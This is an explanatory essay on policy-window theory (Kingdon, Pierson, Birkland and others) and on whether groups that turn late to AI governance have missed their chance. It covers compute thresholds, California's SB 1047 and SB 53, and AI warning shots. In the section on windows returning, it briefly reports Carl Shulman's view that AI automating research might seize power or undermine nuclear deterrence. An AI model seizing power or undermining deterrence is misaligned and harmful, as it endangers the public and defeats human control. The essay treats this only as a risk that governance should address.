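# Closing policy windows and the cost of turning late to AI governance

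## What a policy window is, and what it means to turn to AI governance late

A policy window is a limited period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of becoming law. The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the idea its standard form in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of why the US federal government took up some health and transport questions and ignored others. AI governance means making and enforcing rules for artificial intelligence, from statutes and technical standards to the internal policies of the companies that build AI systems. Kingdon's idea matters here because people and money can reach a new field late, and anyone who arrives late has reason to ask what they missed.

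One answer is that the main cost of turning late is that policy windows have closed. By the time the newcomers arrive, public attention has faded, the industry has organised, or early rules have become entrenched, meaning that interests and institutions have adapted to them, which makes them harder to change. The absence of a rule can become entrenched in the same way. A rival view is that windows return, and open wider as AI becomes more capable. Another is that governments lose more by regulating too early than by regulating late. All of these positions depend on when and why governments change course, which Kingdon tried to explain.

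### The three streams

*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon treated the steps of policymaking as separate streams of activity that can happen in any order. He rejected the textbook order, in which a policymaker identifies a problem, the bureaucracy produces a range of options and the policymaker picks the best. In his account, policy changes markedly only when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood come together at the same time. He drew on documents and some 240 interviews, according to *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016).

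The problem stream consists of the conditions that policymakers have come to see as needing action. Most conditions are never seen this way. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of unemployment, where nobody can make an issue of a 10 per cent rate if it is always 10 per cent, but a jump from 6 to 10 will get attention. Attention can also come from reports that an existing programme is failing, or from a focusing event, which is a sudden occurrence such as a disaster or a product launch. In AI, the obvious candidate is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Kingdon thought that even a large event may not hold attention for long unless it confirms a worry people already had.

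Proposals develop much more slowly than attention shifts. Kingdon described a "policy primeval soup" in which researchers, congressional staff, officials and lobbyists propose, criticise and recombine ideas, often for years, in a process he called softening up. The ideas that survive would work in practice, fit the specialists' values, cost a tolerable amount, and stand some chance with the public and elected politicians. Because attention usually moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch, advocates work out their solutions first and then wait for a problem to attach them to.

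A compute threshold is an example of a technically feasible proposal in AI law. It is a legal trigger set by the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers can estimate this amount before training begins. For most large language models, they can use the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU AI Act and below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Much of the appeal of such a test is that a regulator can apply it without first settling what makes a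 model dangerous. But computation is only a proxy for capability. As training methods improve, developers get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually no longer covers the models that lawmakers meant it to cover.

The politics stream covers elections, changes of personnel, pressure from interest groups, and what Kingdon called the national mood. By this he meant public opinion as politicians perceive it, which can differ from what the polls show. A new government often has a motive for change that the old one lacked. In *From policy theory to application*, Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis give government and parliament the most weight in this stream because they adopt the laws.

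Somebody has to bring the streams together, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues) quotes his definition of them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". They may work inside or outside government, and their defining trait is that they invest time, energy, reputation or money in moving an issue up the agenda. Herweg and colleagues describe a case from Alberta, where a physician who believed in the health benefits of exercise became Minister of Learning and used the office to bring daily physical activity into schools. Walk-to-school schemes in the same province made no progress. Kingdon did not think entrepreneurs could create such opportunities at will, and he compared entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for the big wave.

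Germany's Hartz labour market reforms, which Herweg and colleagues also discuss, show the streams joining at national scale. Gerhard Schröder's government had promised to bring unemployment down to a specific number, but it missed the target for most of its term and did little about it. Half a year before the next election, Schröder appears to have concluded that continued inaction would put re-election at risk, and a commission under Peter Hartz supplied the ideas. The problem had existed all along, and the approaching election turned it into an opening for reform because voters could punish the government.

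### How windows open and close

Kingdon compared a policy window to the launch window for a space flight. Hudson's *Policy Windows* quotes Steffen Brunner's explanation that a crew that misses the window has to wait until the alignment is right again. The comparison offers latecomers some hope, since planetary alignments recur. But alignments recur on a predictable schedule, and only some policy windows do.

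Scheduled windows include elections, annual budgets, and the review or expiry dates that legislators write into statutes. Unscheduled ones follow disasters, scandals, or the unexpected departure of someone powerful. Michael Howlett's 1998 study of Canada followed six issues, including acid rain and capital punishment, through parliamentary debates and committees between 1977 and 1992. Cairney and Jones report that Howlett found routine windows, which follow regular events such as elections, to be far more common than random ones. If AI policy works the same way, many of the dates are publicly known, and a group that missed one can prepare for the next.

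Windows differ in how much change they allow as well as in how often they open. Cairney and Zahariadis suggest describing a window by its size and duration. A budget round comes every year but may allow only small changes. The attacks of 11 September 2001 opened a very large window for action on airport security, national defence and civil liberties. Nobody can know in advance how long such a window will last, so advocates of rival issues race to get theirs addressed first. The event also does not determine the remedy. After Hurricane Katrina, the issues that surfaced included ecological damage, poverty, race and the weakness of federal emergency management, and which of them reached the government's agenda depended on political contest.

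Getting an issue onto the agenda is also different from getting a law passed. Kingdon wrote mostly about the former. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer (2015), in *Straightening the three streams*, added a second act of joining for the decision. An agenda window is thus a chance to have government take up a proposal, and a decision window is a chance to have it adopted. A policy entrepreneur may get an idea onto the agenda, but then an elected politician with standing, a minister or an influential member of parliament, has to assemble a majority for it.

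Kingdon observed that interest groups mostly block or adapt proposals already on the agenda and seldom set the agenda themselves. If so, lobbying by organised industry would do most of its damage in the decision window. A bill with wide public sympathy and a committed sponsor can still face opponents at the vote who were barely visible a year earlier. Someone who looks only at public attention will think the window is open when it has closed for that bill.

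Kingdon gave several reasons why windows close. Participants may feel they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have. They may have tried to get action, failed, and become unwilling to spend more time and political capital on it. The event that opened the window may pass from the news. The people who made change possible may leave office. Sometimes a window closes because no proposal was ready. Similarly, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) says that when agendas are managed poorly, windows can close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them.

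These reasons affect latecomers in different ways. Of these, a missing proposal is the one that earlier investment could most directly have prevented. Nobody in AI governance can keep a sympathetic committee chair from losing an election. People can also feel that a problem has been dealt with because someone else succeeded, even if only in passing a weak law that lets legislators move on to other things. A group that arrives after such a law has passed may find that everyone agrees with its concerns but considers them settled.

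### Attention cycles and sudden breaks

Twelve years before Kingdon's book, the economist Anthony Downs described a more regular pattern. His "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972) divides public attention to a domestic problem into five stages. At first only specialists care about the problem. Then some event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved quickly. Next people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines, partly from discouragement and partly from boredom, and another issue takes its place. In the final stage the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals of interest, though the agencies and programmes created during the period of alarm usually survive.

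Downs and Kingdon both expect attention to fade, but for different reasons. Downs thinks it inevitably fades because people are enthusiastic only until they learn what solving the problem would require. The best time to legislate is therefore early, during the alarm, and a group that arrives as people are learning this has probably missed it. Kingdon also allowed for policy windows that open without any change in the problem, for example when a new government takes office. Downs's account suggests that a group arriving after a wave of public concern has passed should expect a long lull and protect whatever institutions the alarm left behind, whereas Kingdon's suggests that it should prepare a proposal for the next change in the politics.

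Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. The likely ones harm a minority of people, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and stop being exciting. AI may not meet the last condition, because new systems so often put it back in the news.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a third pattern, in which policy changes little for long periods and then changes rapidly in short bursts. They called it punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. Much as in Kingdon's account, policymakers can attend to only a few things at a time, so most issues stay with small groups of specialists who have settled ways of handling them. Occasionally a surge of attention takes an issue beyond these groups, the old relationships break down, and policy may change a great deal at once.

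Baumgartner and Jones disagree with Kingdon about how much preparation a large change needs. Kingdon thought that even the idea behind a dramatic reform had usually spent years circulating among specialists and becoming more acceptable to them. As Cairney and Jones describe the contrast, Baumgartner and Jones found that radical change could happen without much of that preparation when the issue moved to a venue less committed to existing policy, such as a different committee, court or level of government. Latecomers can therefore win with an idea that established experts have not yet accepted, provided they find the right venue. But if a long period of stability follows a burst of change, those who miss the burst may have to live with its results for decades, because the new arrangement will have its own defenders.

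The number of venues open at any time also depends on the law. In the United States, each of the fifty state legislatures can regulate AI unless Congress preempts state law, which means overriding it with federal law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme where the two conflict. Congress can write preemption into a statute, and courts sometimes infer it where Congress has not. A preemptive federal law may set a floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids stricter rules. Congress can also bar state rules on a subject while putting few or no federal rules in their place. A single federal decision could therefore close policy windows in many states at once and prevent others from opening.

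### Can anyone spot a window in advance?

The most damaging criticism of Kingdon's theory is that it works best after the fact, when a historian can infer from a bill's passage or failure whether a window was open. Paul Sabatier, another scholar of the policy process, complained that the theory lacked clear hypotheses. Cairney and Zahariadis, who are sympathetic to Kingdon, concede that windows are the most criticised part of the theory, that they can seem to appear like a deus ex machina in hindsight, and that researchers have not fully explained how anyone knows a window has opened.

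Reviews of how scholars use the theory support the critics. Michael Jones and colleagues (2016) collected 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited it and judged that only 311 applied it. Of those, 80 stated a research question, 39 set out clear hypotheses, and 88 per cent were qualitative. Cairney and Jones then examined 41 studies, mostly from a list Zahariadis had compiled by hand to show the approach at its best, and found three that tested hypotheses. One was Howlett's work on Canada. Another, a survey about violence prevention in Texas schools, found that the same people raised the problems and supplied the solutions, which undercuts the idea of separate streams. The third tested "propositions" that Cairney and Jones considered broad and often specific to the case.

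The literature has kept growing since. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 applications of Kingdon's framework between 2014 and 2022, among the 3,459 articles that cited it. The yearly number rose from 19 to 59. About 27 per cent of the studies concerned health, 25 per cent governance and 13 per cent the environment. Technology was not among the six most studied fields, so anyone who applies the framework to AI is relying mostly on evidence from other fields.

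Scholars have also tried to make the theory testable. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer derived falsifiable hypotheses for parliamentary systems, covering both the agenda and the decision. The later guide by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis concentrates on one core hypothesis, that the agenda is more likely to change when a window opens, the streams are ready and a policy entrepreneur pushes for the change. The guide explains how to check each of these. The problem stream is ready if an indicator, event or report drew policymakers' attention to a condition and somebody succeeded in presenting it as a problem. The policy stream is ready if at least one proposal meets the tests of feasibility, values, cost and political receptivity. The politics stream is ready if a specific politician in a key position actively supports the proposal and is willing to build a majority, even if that majority does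 not yet exist.

In this scheme, a window can open in two ways. A problem window requires a worsening indicator, critical feedback or a focusing event, along with evidence that policymakers thought it mattered, most plausibly because it threatened their re-election. A political window requires a change in the government or parliament, or a shift in the national mood. A researcher can record most of these things before knowing the outcome, but the national mood is the least reliable of them. In a study of the German labour reforms, Zohlnhöfer found that key actors had misjudged it, so a researcher can measure public opinion correctly and still be wrong about what politicians believed they could do.

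The more useful advice is to study failures too. A study that looks only at laws that passed cannot show that open windows made the difference, because it leaves out the windows that produced nothing. Herweg and colleagues point to a few studies that do examine failures. One, by Venters and co-authors, traced the failure of a national sales tax for education under President Nixon to the state of the political stream. Another, by Zahariadis, examined six windows for privatising British Rail between 1974 and 1992, before its sale in 1993. Four were political windows and two were problem windows. Zahariadis compared the attempts that failed with those that succeeded and found that the entrepreneurs' position and strategy mattered a good deal. One railway proves little about AI, but the case shows that a policy can go through more than one window before it is adopted.

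The same standard applies to arguments about AI. A claim that the window for an AI law closed in a given year is informative only if it specifies what would have shown beforehand that the window was open: which event or indicator had lawmakers' attention, which text was ready, and which politician with power over the outcome was backing it. If all of these were in place and the bill still failed, something other than a closed window explains the failure. If none were, the window may never have been open.

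### What counts as moving late

A late pivot is a shift of staff, money or effort into AI governance after the evidence or the opportunity that called for it has appeared. For example, a foundation might change its grants, a technical research group might hire lawyers, or an engineer might leave their job to work for a legislature. A pivot can be late by one of these measures and not the other. A foundation that ignored early warnings about AI and moved three years later is late relative to the evidence, but if no legislature was ready to act in those three years, it may still be in time for the first real opportunity.

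The delay has three parts, which resemble the lags that economists distinguish in monetary and fiscal policy. An organisation takes time to notice the evidence, more time to decide to move, and still more to become effective. Suppose a foundation notices that an event matters five months after it happens. The board takes another nine months to agree on a new programme. Recruiting staff, learning the subject and becoming known to the people who write bills takes eighteen months more. The foundation becomes effective 32 months after the event. A US Congress lasts two years, so an entire Congress could begin and end within that delay, and any bill introduced in it that had not passed by the end would die.

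Outsiders can see a board vote or a press release more easily than the time a new team needs before anyone listens to it. Kingdon's work suggests that this time is hard to shorten. In his account, successful policy entrepreneurs are persistent, well connected and skilled at negotiation, and they have a claim to be heard because they have expertise, speak for a large group or hold a position of authority. Established specialists may resist initiatives from less experienced advocates. Softening up a proposal also takes time, even for a new arrival with a large budget, unless the issue has moved to a venue where the old specialists have little influence.

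The kind of work funded also affects the result. According to a 2007 article reproduced by the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, funding only research to define a problem is less likely to succeed than combining that research with advocacy for proposals tied to the problem. An organisation that turns to AI governance late and produces only reports may therefore have little more influence than it had before.

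A latecomer can shorten the wait by funding groups that already have contacts and draft texts, hiring people whose expertise gives them a hearing from the first day, or joining an effort already under way. Cairney and Zahariadis note that when major legislation looks likely to pass in the United States, interested parties rush to attach their favoured solutions to the bill. That option suits a latecomer with a narrow request, such as a reporting duty or whistleblower protection, far better than one hoping to change what the bill is mainly about.

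## The view that windows close quickly and latecomers lose most

Independent researchers, think tanks and AI companies have all warned that the window for AI policy is about to close. In *The case for targeted regulation* (October 2024), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on governments to act within eighteen months and wrote that "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". It feared that delay would lead to hasty rules that slowed progress and prevented little harm. Two months later, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, urged faster action in *Time's Up for AI Policy*. He expected decisions over the next few months to shape how governments handle AI that outperforms people in nearly every domain. Among these decisions were the first acts of the second Trump administration and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. He wrote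 that people who could help should do so "now or in the next few months" rather than plan to have an impact several years later.

Brundage also wanted comprehensive US regulation by the end of 2025. His *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* (2026) lists timely strong regulation among the opportunities already missed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act had become law, but in his view lobbying had badly weakened both. They required companies to publish a safety policy, however poor, but did not require anyone outside a company to check that it followed the policy. Brundage still hoped governments could remove perhaps 80 per cent of the risk by concentrating on the most capable companies and the worst outcomes.

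By September 2026 OpenAI was making the argument too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, described "a closing window to establish durable safeguards" and called waiting too long the greater risk. All of these writers have some stake. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to obey the laws they are asking for, and Brundage runs an organisation that promotes AI auditing. A 2026 forum post, *The bottleneck is political will not research*, also urges advocates to use a brief window of attention, and its author discloses running a think tank that does the kind of work the post recommends.

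None of them says that closed windows are the main loss from moving late. Brundage comes closest, but his list of losses from 2025 also includes pandemic defences, unpatched software and underfunded safety research, which would have needed time and money however willing Congress was to act. The full thesis must combine the warnings about brief opportunities with the claims that decisions made during them last and that people need a long time to become able to influence those decisions. *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, argues for a version of the last claim. It says governments take so long to build the capacity to regulate well that they may have too little time left to prepare if they wait for uncertainty to clear. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, likewise contrasts regulatory processes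 that take years with much faster changes in the technology.

*The Closing Window*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is about whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide to. They might not be if advanced chips have spread widely, if better algorithms have cut the computation that a dangerous model needs, or if a developer has already released such a model. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, even if lawmakers regain their interest in AI. This is a strong reason to act quickly, but it concerns what remains physically possible, whereas Kingdon's windows concern what lawmakers are willing to do.

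Not all advocates of AI safety believe they are running out of time. In *The Flood* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht reports that the main US coalition expects rising public concern and state campaigns to bring it better federal terms later, and so tries to defeat deals it considers premature.

### How attention, opposition and the first law close a window

Public attention matters to a bill because legislators have little time. When the public is alarmed about AI, a committee chair has a reason to schedule a hearing, and members who oppose the bill risk looking careless. If another issue takes over before the vote, the bill loses priority and its sponsor has less bargaining power, so the bill can fail even if no member has changed their mind about AI.

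The international AI summits show how fast governments' interest can change. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, in November 2023. Fifteen months later France called its own the AI Action Summit, and US vice-president JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* (2025), gives several possible reasons, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of rivalry over AI. These are mostly changes in Kingdon's politics stream, and they can happen even if the public remains just as worried.

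Fifteen months is very little time for a newcomer. A foundation that began hiring on the day of the British summit and took eighteen months to become effective would have been ready in May 2025, three months after the Paris summit. But an early start would not have guaranteed success. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that the changed politics had made the safety movement's 2023 playbook obsolete, so some of what the early arrivals had learned was also out of date.

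Companies have a stronger incentive to organise than the public does. A safety rule may cost a few developers a great deal, while its benefits are spread thinly over millions of people, most of whom will leave the campaigning to others. Once a bill is published, a company's lawyers can estimate what it would cost rather than guess, which gives the company a reason to hire lobbyists, find allies and pay for advertising. This opposition stays organised after the vote and is ready for the next bill. Brundage notes that super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, were set up in 2025 specifically to stop AI regulation.

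The thesis depends on whether opposition grows with time or appears only when somebody introduces a serious bill. If companies mostly respond to bills, the first ambitious bill would meet resistance whenever it came, and waiting a year would postpone the fight by a year. Delay would then hurt mainly because the industry would be richer and the government more dependent on its products. Organised companies also don't always become more hostile. Lehane announced OpenAI's support for four California bills and said the company had previously declined to endorse some of them. He attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

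The first law can also set the terms for later ones. Once it is in force, companies design their procedures around it and other legislatures borrow its definitions. Someone who wants a stronger rule must show that the improvement justifies changing a system people already use. Lehane recommends part of this process under the name "reverse federalism". States would adopt common safeguards, which would become a national baseline in practice, and Congress could eventually write that baseline into federal law. He adds that harmonisation should not freeze the requirements. Even so, a group that arrives after several states have settled on a text will probably be arguing to amend it.

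An entrenched first law preserves its mistakes along with its protections. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* says the AI policy window opened in 2022, before most of the truly harmful capabilities had appeared. Much early legislation therefore had to address systems that did not yet exist.

### Pierson's argument about increasing returns

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, by the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), gives the best-developed explanation of why early decisions last. Pierson defines path dependence as a process in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely. The benefits of staying on the path grow compared with those of leaving it, so a once-plausible alternative becomes harder and harder to adopt.

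Pierson illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draws are largely luck, but they change the odds for all the later ones, and the mix eventually settles at a proportion nobody could have predicted. If a bystander slips an extra red ball into the urn at the start, the expected final share of red rises from 50 per cent to 67 per cent. If the bystander waits until the urn holds fifty balls of each colour, the extra ball raises the expected share only to 50.5 per cent, about a thirtieth of the earlier increase.

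Politics follows this pattern only under certain conditions. Pierson takes four of them from the economist Brian Arthur's work on competing technologies, and all four have parallels in AI policy.

Large set-up costs give people a reason to keep using a system they have already paid for. Compulsory safety audits would require trained auditors, agreed methods and secure access to the models. Brundage says there are too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of companies rigorously, and that there might have been enough by late 2026 if governments had created the demand sooner. Once firms have invested in one kind of audit, a law requiring another kind would make much of their investment worthless.

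Learning effects arise because people get better at using a system with practice. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy and the Institute for Law & AI have produced a scholarly commentary solely on the EU AI Act's provisions for general-purpose models. The institute describes the commentary as the first of its kind. Lawyers and officials who have mastered these provisions will find them easier to apply, and rewriting them would waste some of that knowledge.

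Coordination effects make a rule more attractive as more places adopt it. A developer that sells its model throughout the United States can send the same safety report to every state that requires the same contents. A state that copies an existing law therefore adds less to developers' compliance costs than one that writes its own, even if the new law would be better.

Pierson's remaining condition is adaptive expectations, meaning that people act on what they expect others to do and so help to bring it about. Brundage has heard influential people in AI companies and government repeat that nothing happens in an election year, and he thinks the belief is self-fulfilling. If everyone puts off negotiating a federal bill because they expect Congress to do nothing, Congress will have no agreed bill to pass, and the absence of a rule will become entrenched.

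Pierson expected these effects to be stronger in politics than in markets. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis had objected that an inferior technology rarely keeps its lead for long, because investors can profit by backing a better one. Pierson replied that nobody can patent a better political institution, and people served by a bad one have no rival to switch to. A politician who faces re-election in two years has little reason to accept the disruption of switching now when the benefits will arrive under someone else. Lawmakers also deliberately make some decisions hard to reverse, to bind their opponents. Those who gain authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour, so a small early advantage may become a large one.

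He did not claim that all of politics works this way. Ordinary policies are easier to change than constitutions, and a government can sometimes order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did with the metric system. He also accepted that knowing about path dependence may not much help policymakers who cannot tell in advance which path they are on. People later applied the idea less carefully. Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, observed that it had come to cover almost any process where someone could find or claim evidence of increasing returns.

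Pierson's argument gives latecomers more reason to worry about institutions than about numerical thresholds, because institutions are harder to change once they are in place. Raising a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP means editing a number and perhaps dropping some companies from a list. Replacing a system of licensed auditors would threaten people's jobs and investments, and those people would lobby to keep the system.

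### What happened after close referendums

Pierson offered a theory with examples. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured how long policy choices last, using more than 800 policies put to referendums in US states since 1900 that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Whether a measure gets 49.9 or 50.1 per cent of the vote is largely a matter of luck, so measures that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed should be alike in most other ways. If those that passed are more often in force decades later, the vote itself is probably the reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

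Passing a measure raised the chance that the policy would be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the policies that failed were eventually adopted, mostly within the first few years or decades, and after that the gap shrank very slowly.

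This is very good for a group that wins early. A narrow defeat roughly halves a policy's long-run chances, which is a serious loss but doesn't close the window permanently. Defeated campaigners often try again. Carrie Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used a similar design to study local votes on preserving land. Municipalities where a measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums on average.

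A latecomer loses less than the full difference between winning and losing, because its help might not have changed the result. Suppose its money and staff would have raised a measure's chance of passing by 10 points, from 45 to 55 per cent. Passing raises the chance of having the policy later by 40 points, so the latecomer's absence lowers that chance by 4 points (10 per cent of 40). The loss is larger if nobody else would have taken up the cause. Freitas-Groff estimated that a successful campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by around 60 points when the comparison excludes further attempts.

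Freitas-Groff explains the persistence differently from Pierson. He found no evidence that policies build their own support or that voters change their minds after a measure passes. The data fit a simpler account, in which a measure reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and people stop thinking about it afterwards. Fading attention would then explain most of the persistence, because few people care enough to reopen the question, whether the measure passed or failed.

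That makes the finding harder to apply to AI, which keeps returning to the news. In the referendum data, policies lasted less well when they affected more people directly or had received more coverage before the campaign. Among proposals with more than 55 per cent support, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after a century, because popular measures are more likely to pass eventually anyway. Tax proposals and congressional bills that failed often passed later in a weaker form, since the parties can bargain over the amount or the wording. AI bills also leave much to bargain over, including thresholds, penalties and deadlines, so a defeated one may be more likely to return in a weaker form than to disappear. This happened in California, where SB 53 followed the vetoed SB 1047.

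### Early wins that did not last

Studies of US federal programmes are less encouraging for early winners. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that they found remarkably high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations. These were more common when control of Congress changed parties, and they spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration. Howell rejected the common assumption among researchers that enacted laws are essentially permanent.

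Their study measures how often programmes lose ground after enactment, which is a different question from Freitas-Groff's. It has no comparison group of similar programmes that Congress narrowly rejected, so it cannot show how much difference enactment made in the long run. Even a programme that loses half its budget may exist only because its supporters won the original vote. Still, a group that wins an early AI law should expect to have to defend it, particularly after an election, and a group that loses early may find the law easier to weaken than it seemed.

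Large laws can also lose pieces while surviving as a whole. Gabriel Scheffler (2024), a legal scholar, examined parts of the Affordable Care Act that Congress or the courts later repealed or scaled back, some before they took effect. He attributes this partly to what he calls enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs, in which choices that help a law pass also make it easier to dismantle. Campaigners rushing to use a policy window are especially likely to accept these tradeoffs.

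The United States has already lost one early AI measure. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes it as the country's main framework for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. President Trump was able to rescind it fifteen months later, in January 2025, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order without asking Congress.

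AI regulation resembles both the referendum measures and the spending programmes. A statute usually stays in force until a majority votes to repeal it, so inattention helps it survive, as Freitas-Groff found with referendums. But a regulator needs money every year to hire engineers and investigate companies, and a legislature can cut that funding without amending the statute. Compute thresholds also go out of date, unlike land-preservation measures. A statute's survival is therefore weak evidence that anyone is enforcing it. Brundage considers enforcement of the EU AI Act vulnerable to political pressure from the United States. A group that arrived too late to influence a statute's wording could still press for inspectors and budgets each year.

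## The view that windows return, and open wider as AI advances

A group that misses the chance to shape one AI law may still be able to help write the next. People who hold this view contrast AI with ordinary disasters such as floods. After a flood, residents rebuild, press coverage fades, and each year without another flood weakens the case for better defences. AI companies, however, keep releasing more capable systems, which affect people who had no stake in the previous debate. A bill that legislators thought premature in one session may therefore have more supporters in the next, even if its sponsors do little to recruit them.

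On this view, the privatisation of British Rail, which had six policy windows, is a better guide to AI than Freitas-Groff's referendums. After the veto of SB 1047, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely", but three months later California enacted SB 53, a weaker second attempt.

### Why support may grow

The researcher Carl Shulman argued for later action in a July 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can automate AI research. At that point AI might also be able to seize power or undermine nuclear deterrence. Politicians would then have much clearer evidence of the danger, and Shulman thinks political momentum for action would be far greater. He also thinks having six months rather than two to make such a system safe could matter a great deal, while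 a pause of the same length in 2023 would have achieved much less.

For this reason he did not support the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, though he supported a later statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He worried that an early voluntary pause would use up willingness that would be more valuable later. The most cautious companies would be most likely to take part, so the least cautious would gain on them.

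The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, a series of posts on a discussion site for effective altruists, also addressed timing. One post, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, predicted that people would call for more and stricter regulation as AI improved. Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, summarised the debate and discussed a "surgical pause", which would start only once safety researchers had advanced models to experiment on.

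Much depends on whether campaigners use up political will by asking early. They might, if legislators pass a modest law and then feel they have dealt with AI. But some advocates of a pause reply to Shulman that nobody can time such a request well, and that people are more likely to accept an idea in a crisis if they already know it. Kingdon's account of softening up supports them. Shulman's argument is also mainly about costly measures. He welcomed President Biden's executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, because requiring developers to report on the training of powerful models would let officials see dangers coming and regulate in response. Later support may therefore depend on evidence from early rules, which also need a policy window to pass.

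### When a disaster leads to a law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland has studied how disasters change policy. He calls an event a "potential focusing event" if it is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. It is only "potential" because many such events lead to nothing more than a few hearings.

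In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He found that whether a disaster led to policy change depended largely on whether an organised policy community had proposals ready. Seismologists and engineers had long worked together on earthquake safety, so after a large earthquake they could press Congress for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and congressional hearings after a storm dealt much more with relief for victims than with preventing damage from the next one.

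When the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills, and partly over whether federal law should preempt stricter state laws. The spill broke the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990 without preempting the states. Its supporters could draw on liability proposals from the earlier debate rather than having to invent a scheme while the spill was in the news.

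Organisation helps less when a community is split. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, opponents of nuclear power cited the accident as proof of the danger, and the industry pointed out that very little radiation had escaped. An AI incident could divide people in the same way, especially if a company stops the system before anyone is hurt. The later overview *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* cautions that focusing events work differently in different fields and periods, so we cannot use Birkland's comparison to estimate how likely an AI accident is to produce a law.

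Nuclear safety offers a good example of a second window. After Three Mile Island, experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency drafted voluntary guidelines on warning other countries about an accident and helping them respond. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments turned them into two binding conventions. The Fukushima accident in 2011 received the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan. Even the Chernobyl conventions were modest, since neither limited how countries built their reactors.

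AI's growth also may not keep opening windows, because it is often gradual, whereas focusing events, by Birkland's definition, are sudden. If each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last, people may get used to each one without ever demanding a law. The worsening indicators Kingdon describes could still open a window, but somebody would have to measure them and persuade lawmakers that the change was serious.

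### Whether a useful warning shot will come

Many people in AI governance expect the sudden event to be a warning shot, an incident that makes a much larger danger believable before it arrives. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post by advocates of an immediate halt to frontier AI development, lists eight conditions for success. The event must be likely, come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. The public must also blame AI for it and turn against further development, and advocates must have a policy response ready.

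The authors leave out the last condition, which depends little on the type of event, and apply the others to several possible events. A pandemic made with AI's help would be terrifying, but investigators might never trace it to AI, just as they have not settled the origin of COVID-19. Governments might even respond by investing in AI for medical research. A cyberattack would be easier to attribute, but people have already seen many. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, led to queues and panic buying, whereas a 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours made little lasting impression outside the security community. The authors conclude it is quite plausible that no warning shot will bring an adequate response.

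However, they consider a response adequate only if it prevents superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. An accident that failed to stop AI development could still lead Congress to require incident reports or independent tests, so their pessimism applies less to ordinary AI bills.

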